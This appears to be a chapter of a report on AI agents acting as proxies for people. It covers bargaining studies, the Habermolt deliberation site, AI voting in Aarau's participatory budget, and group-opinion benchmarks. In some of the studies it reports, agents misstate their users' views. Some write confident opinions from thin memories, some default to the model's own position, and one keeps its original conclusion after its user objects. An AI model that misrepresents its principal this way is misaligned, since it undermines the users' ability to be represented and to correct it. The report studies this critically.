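Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference to their results. Differences in study design may explain the conflict. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote the instructions themselves, so differences in machine fluency had their full effect. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone, and each agent's instructions drew on the interview. That may have levelled out differences in how well people write prompts, as when Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from people's choices. Project Deal's participants also all worked for an AI company, so they probably differed less in machine fluency than the general public does. An experiment in which the same users both wrote their own instructions and were interviewed by Claude could test this explanation.

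Prices also don't measure everything a proxy does in its user's name. One employee told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". An agent that wore down a colleague to get him the best price would have succeeded by Imas and colleagues' measure but misrepresented him. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a similar problem. People in its experiments seemed to trade according to unwritten rules of fairness. Agents that calculated the best offer from probabilities maximised their gains, but other players often rejected their offers, which could be harmful in dealings where reputation matters. The paper recommends measuring an agent's results, conduct and alignment separately.

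### Sending an agent to a discussion

A user can judge a bargaining agent by the price it gets. In a political discussion, the user has to judge the agent by what it says, which the user may never read. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions on their users' behalf to 140 deliberations on Habermolt, the public website that Low and colleagues launched. That is an average of about 15 opinions per agent.

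An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a memory. On a schedule she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent her. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her about the topic before writing.

The agents then look for a statement that the group can support. Any agent may propose one after reading everybody's opinions, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The website picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the proposals in pairs and chooses the one that beats all the others, if there is one. When a new proposal arrives, the software places it in the middle of each existing ranking. Until the agents reconsider, a user's ranking can therefore include a position that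 neither she nor her agent chose.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts and equals 1 when the representations point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From its memory of the user | 766 | 0.745 |
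| Outside Habermolt, on software the user ran herself | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview about the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents had been instructed to state the user's position in the first sentence, and to say so if her profile gave no clear signal. Low and colleagues point out that all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of the user, but they counted any memory of at least 200 characters, about two sentences, as substantial. A memory that short could hardly contain a view on technical safety governance, so many of the agents should probably have admitted that they didn't know.

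Agents with longer profiles gave opinions that were slightly more similar to other agents' opinions, with a correlation of 0.15. Low and colleagues caution that users with long profiles may be a narrower group of people, but the result doesn't support the idea that simply storing more about a user makes an agent more distinctive.

Similarity is an indirect measure of representation because it doesn't compare any opinion with what the user actually thinks. A set of random opinions would also look diverse. The interviewed users had chosen their topics, so they may have held more unusual views on them, and only 33 opinions came from these users. The identical openings are harder to explain as real agreement, since people who agree seldom use the same words. They suggest that the model's default often replaced the user's view, which is the average-answer problem.

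The interview can also influence what it records. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a post about the project by Low and Duys, gives the example of a proposal to ban social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also decides which answers to store and how to interpret vague ones.

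### Agreement that satisfies the agents

Low and colleagues then used ten Habermolt deliberations to compare its way of reaching a group statement with nine others. Two language models read each agent's profile and opinion, and judged whether that agent would prefer a method's statement to one that a single model had written from all the opinions. They also scored how ready each statement was for practical use, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

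| Method | Preferred to the simple summary, per cent (first judge / second judge) | Readiness for use (first judge / second judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own ranking | 62 / 93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26 / 87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between specificity and support, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline loses some supporters. Habermolt's winning statements were the most acceptable and fairly vague. But the two judges disagreed about the specific statements. One found that agents usually rejected them, and the other found that agents usually preferred them to the simple summary. Only one judge's results therefore support the claim that agents don't recognise specific statements as their own.

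Both judges also relied on what the agents had written. If an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement could match the agent's opinions perfectly and its user would still reject it. The comparison therefore can't show that the result represents the users, only that a method combines their agents' opinions well.

### Corrections that few users make

Habermolt's main safeguard is that users can change anything their agents have said. They can edit an opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the website immediately recalculates the group's statement. A weekly email shows each user the contribution that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

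Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 weren't necessarily misrepresented, since a user who agrees with her agent has nothing to revise. But their silence can't count as approval, because nobody knows how many of them looked at what their agent had submitted.

Low and colleagues recorded only 15 criticisms that users sent to their agents, about half of them after an email asked the users to review risky contributions. Some agents had expressed a view too strongly. One user, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Other agents had left out considerations that the user wanted to include alongside the main point, and one had written in a style that its user couldn't understand.

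Asking for a rewrite didn't always help. One user objected to an argument on the grounds that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent added the historical point but kept its original conclusion in favour of a world government, and the user gave up. In two of the nine rewrites that users accepted, the users had added substantial text of their own. The developers' instructions to the agents forbade hedging and phrases such as "on the other hand", which may also partly explain why the opinions were too strong.

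A correction also usually updates the agent's memory, which affects its future opinions, but doesn't change the opinions it has already given elsewhere. If Kate's agent has misdescribed her attitude to risk in 15 deliberations, she has to find and correct each one. A single misunderstanding therefore creates more work the more an agent does for its user. The website also doesn't prompt her to say whether she is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. She would want every mistaken opinion corrected, but if she has changed her mind, she might want her old opinions to stand as a record of what she used to think.

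Low and Duys say they designed revision as an afterthought and came to see it as the part that matters most. They think users have little reason to check an agent when the outcome of a deliberation changes nothing. If people never come back to correct their agent, they say, it stops representing them and "reflects the firm that built its foundation model". Agents built on the same model would then express much the same views, on a platform that only looks participatory.

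The warning is plausible. A neglected agent keeps its user's memory file, but the file goes out of date and topics come up that it doesn't cover, so the agent's opinions come more and more from the default. Habermolt's data don't show this happening over time, nor do they show an effect particular to one firm. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar to one another as those of Habermolt's own agents. The similarity may therefore come from tendencies that many language models share, and letting users choose between firms would not reduce it much.

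### Proxies in a city's budget vote

Votes are easier to check than opinions, because a researcher can compare a proxy's ballot with the one its user cast. *Generative AI voting* makes this comparison for a participatory budget, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend public money (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in *EPJ Data Science*, February 2026).

In 2023, 1,703 people in the Swiss town of Aarau each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The researchers had survey answers from 505 of them, including their demographics, their political interests, the kinds of project they favoured and what they hoped the result would bring. Six language models received each person's answers and voted in that person's place. The researchers also used a survey of 3,314 Aarau residents about five hypothetical projects, and records of about 17,000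 voters in American national elections. The researchers count 363 elections, but most are combinations of models, ballot types and counting rules applied to the same few sets of voters.

To compare two ballots, the researchers looked at pairs of options and checked whether the proxy preferred the same one as the voter:

| Vote | Options | Match with individual ballots, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| US national elections, 2012 to 2020 | 2 | 84.5 |
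| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0 |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 5.7 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A two-way choice has only one pair of options, and random guessing would be right half the time, while 33 projects make 528 pairs. Even so, a proxy can often predict a person's vote for president from her party, but party is little help in predicting whether she would prefer a playground or a concert.

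The most useful information was what voters had said about the kinds of project they liked. Leaving it out reduced the match by 18.1 per cent, while leaving out their political interests reduced it by 3.5 per cent. A small neural network trained on the same survey answers matched individual ballots slightly better than the language models did. Both results resemble those for digital twins, which did best when the profile was relevant to the question and often did worse than ordinary statistical methods.

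The form of the ballot influenced the proxies' choices much more than people's. Majumdar and colleagues compared each voter's choices across ballot types, such as choosing one project or distributing points. Human choices were 97.1 per cent consistent, compared with 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini's. Redesigning a ballot could therefore change what many proxies vote for, even if residents' own choices would stay almost the same.

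### What the counting rule changes

The result of a vote by assistants can match the result of a vote by their users much better than the individual ballots match, depending on how the organisers count the votes. The "utilitarian greedy" rule funds projects in order of votes received, skipping any that the remaining money can't cover. Under the method of equal shares, each voter controls an equal part of the budget and can spend it only on projects she voted for. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it together.

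Suppose ten voters have a budget of £100 and can each vote for more than one project. Six vote for a playground and five for a car park, each of which costs £100. Four vote for library books at £30, and three others vote for benches at £20. The greedy rule spends everything on the playground. If one proxy wrongly votes for the car park instead of the playground, the car park leads by six votes to five and gets the whole budget.

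With equal shares, each voter has £10. The playground's supporters have only £60 between them and the car park's have £50, so neither project can win. The books win because their four supporters have £40, and the benches win because their three have £30. The mistaken proxy doesn't change the result. Even if another proxy failed to vote for the books, the remaining three supporters could still pay £30.

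In the study, group results under equal shares and a similar rule had an average match of 69.9 per cent with the human results, 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares usually produces more winners, which by itself raises the score. With equal numbers of winners, the advantage was 22.8 per cent.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the advantage to how little support cheap projects need. In their results, equal shares still kept 84 per cent of the winning projects when 80 per cent of the voters were missing and nobody voted in their place. If losing most ballots has so little effect, inaccurate ballots can have little effect too, so a good group result is weak evidence that the proxies are accurate. This is the weakness of judging representatives by whether they produce equivalent outcomes. Still, a town that expects some bad proxies has good reason to choose a rule that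 limits the damage.

### Which voters the proxies represent worst

The proxies were less accurate for active voters than for people who seemed likely to abstain. The researchers used the survey to pick out voters with low engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some with proxies' ballots and calculated how much of the lost match with the full result came back:

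recovery = (match with proxies − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

If the result matched the full vote at 60 per cent without the missing voters and at 80 per cent with their proxies, the proxies would have recovered 20 of the 40 points lost, or 50 per cent. Under equal shares, proxies for people with low engagement recovered up to 50 per cent more than proxies for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40 per cent for people with weak digital skills and about 25 per cent for people with little trust. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that voters with an active profile "appear irreplaceable", because the models couldn't estimate their choices accurately.

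The people this part of the study treated as abstainers came from a group of 252 who had all voted and answered two surveys. Even the least engaged were probably more interested than a resident who ignored the whole process, and someone who never votes may want quite different projects. The six models tested are also old by now (GPT-4o mini matched individual ballots best), and newer ones might do better.

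If the pattern holds, proxies offered to the public would be least accurate for people who think hard about local projects, although those people might notice the errors. People with little interest would get more accurate proxies but would be unlikely to check them. Majumdar and colleagues, who don't advocate replacing voters, would limit proxies to people who want to take part but face some obstacle, and exclude those who abstain on purpose.

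### When errors cancel and when they don't

In a simple two-way vote, the result depends on whose votes the proxies get wrong as well as on how many. Suppose 52 per cent of voters support A and the rest support B. If a is the share who support A, e<sub>A</sub> the error rate for A's supporters and e<sub>B</sub> the error rate for B's supporters, then

A's share of the proxy vote = a(1 − e<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − a)e<sub>B</sub>

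Suppose 52 per cent of users support A and 48 per cent support its opponent. If every proxy has an 80 per cent chance of voting as its user would, whichever side the user is on, A receives 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 51.2 per cent. A still wins, because mistakes in one direction nearly cancel those in the other. If the same number of mistakes, 20 per cent of all votes, fall entirely on A's supporters, A receives 52 − 20 = 32 per cent and loses.

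| Share of votes that are wrong | Whose votes they are | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both sides, at the same rate | 51.2% |
| 20% | A's supporters only | 32% |
| 3% | A's supporters only | 49% |
| 96% | Equal numbers from each side | 52% |

In the third row, the proxies are 97 per cent accurate but still elect the wrong side. In the last row, 48 of A's 52 supporters and all 48 of B's have proxies that vote the wrong way, yet the total is exactly right. This is the same problem as in the town of Nates and Kates. Neither individual accuracy nor a correct group result guarantees the other.

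Errors that favour neither option are safe only in large groups. With 100,000 voters, A would almost certainly win with about 51.2 per cent. With 1,000 voters, random variation in the proxies' mistakes would give A about an 18 per cent chance of failing to get a majority.

There is also little reason to expect errors to fall equally on each side. In the American data, Majumdar and colleagues found that left-wing views were associated with a better match between voter and proxy, and being white with a worse one. If millions of proxies use one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a sentence like the ones that reversed Hall's delegate could change many votes at once. Testers should report error rates separately for each side of every important question, because an overall error rate of 20 per cent could belong to either of the first two rows.

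### Predicting a group's spread of answers

Some evaluations are designed to test how well a model represents groups. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs large international discussions about AI, proposes one in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. The tester gives a model a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, along with the group's real answers to several questions. For example, the model might be told that 70 per cent of the group find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. The model then predicts how the group divided on a question it hasn't seen, such as whether people should form emotional bonds with chatbots.

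The model must predict what percentage of the group chose each possible answer, and the tester compares these predictions with the real percentages. A model that can predict only the majority view will therefore do badly on a question that divides the group. The framework also tests whether predictions improve with more information about a group and whether they are equally good for different populations. The data come from the organisation's Global Dialogues, which involve thousands of people around the world. The organisation is piloting the test and plans to publish a ranking of models.

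A model that passed could give a government a first idea of how rural voters might react to a climate policy. Passing would show that the model has more information about the group than a stereotype provides, and can apply it to a new question. Similar scores for different populations would also show that the model doesn't represent some groups much better than others.

The Collective Intelligence Project claims more than this. It says the framework will provide the benchmarks that users need to trust a model as a reliable proxy for their own interests, and mentions people who let an agent negotiate for them. But nothing in the test involves predicting one person's answer. Suppose 50 per cent of a group choose one answer, 30 per cent choose another and 20 per cent a third, and the model predicts these figures perfectly. If it then gave each woman an answer at random in those proportions,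 it would match

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

or 38 per cent of them. Giving every woman the most common answer would match 50 per cent. The model's knowledge of the group is perfect in both cases, and it knows nothing about which woman gave which answer.

A user would learn more if the model failed than if it passed. If a model misjudges how opinion divides among people like Kate, its starting guess about her will probably be poor, and she will have to correct it on more subjects. A low score for one population would also be a sign to developers that proxies for its members need longer interviews or more frequent questions.

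A developer could adapt the test to individuals. The model would receive Kate's answers to some questions and estimate the percentage chance that she would choose each possible answer to another question. The score should penalise confident mistakes heavily, since otherwise the model could improve its average by always putting 100 per cent on the most likely answer. The group's percentages would serve as the baseline, as the item mean did for digital twins.
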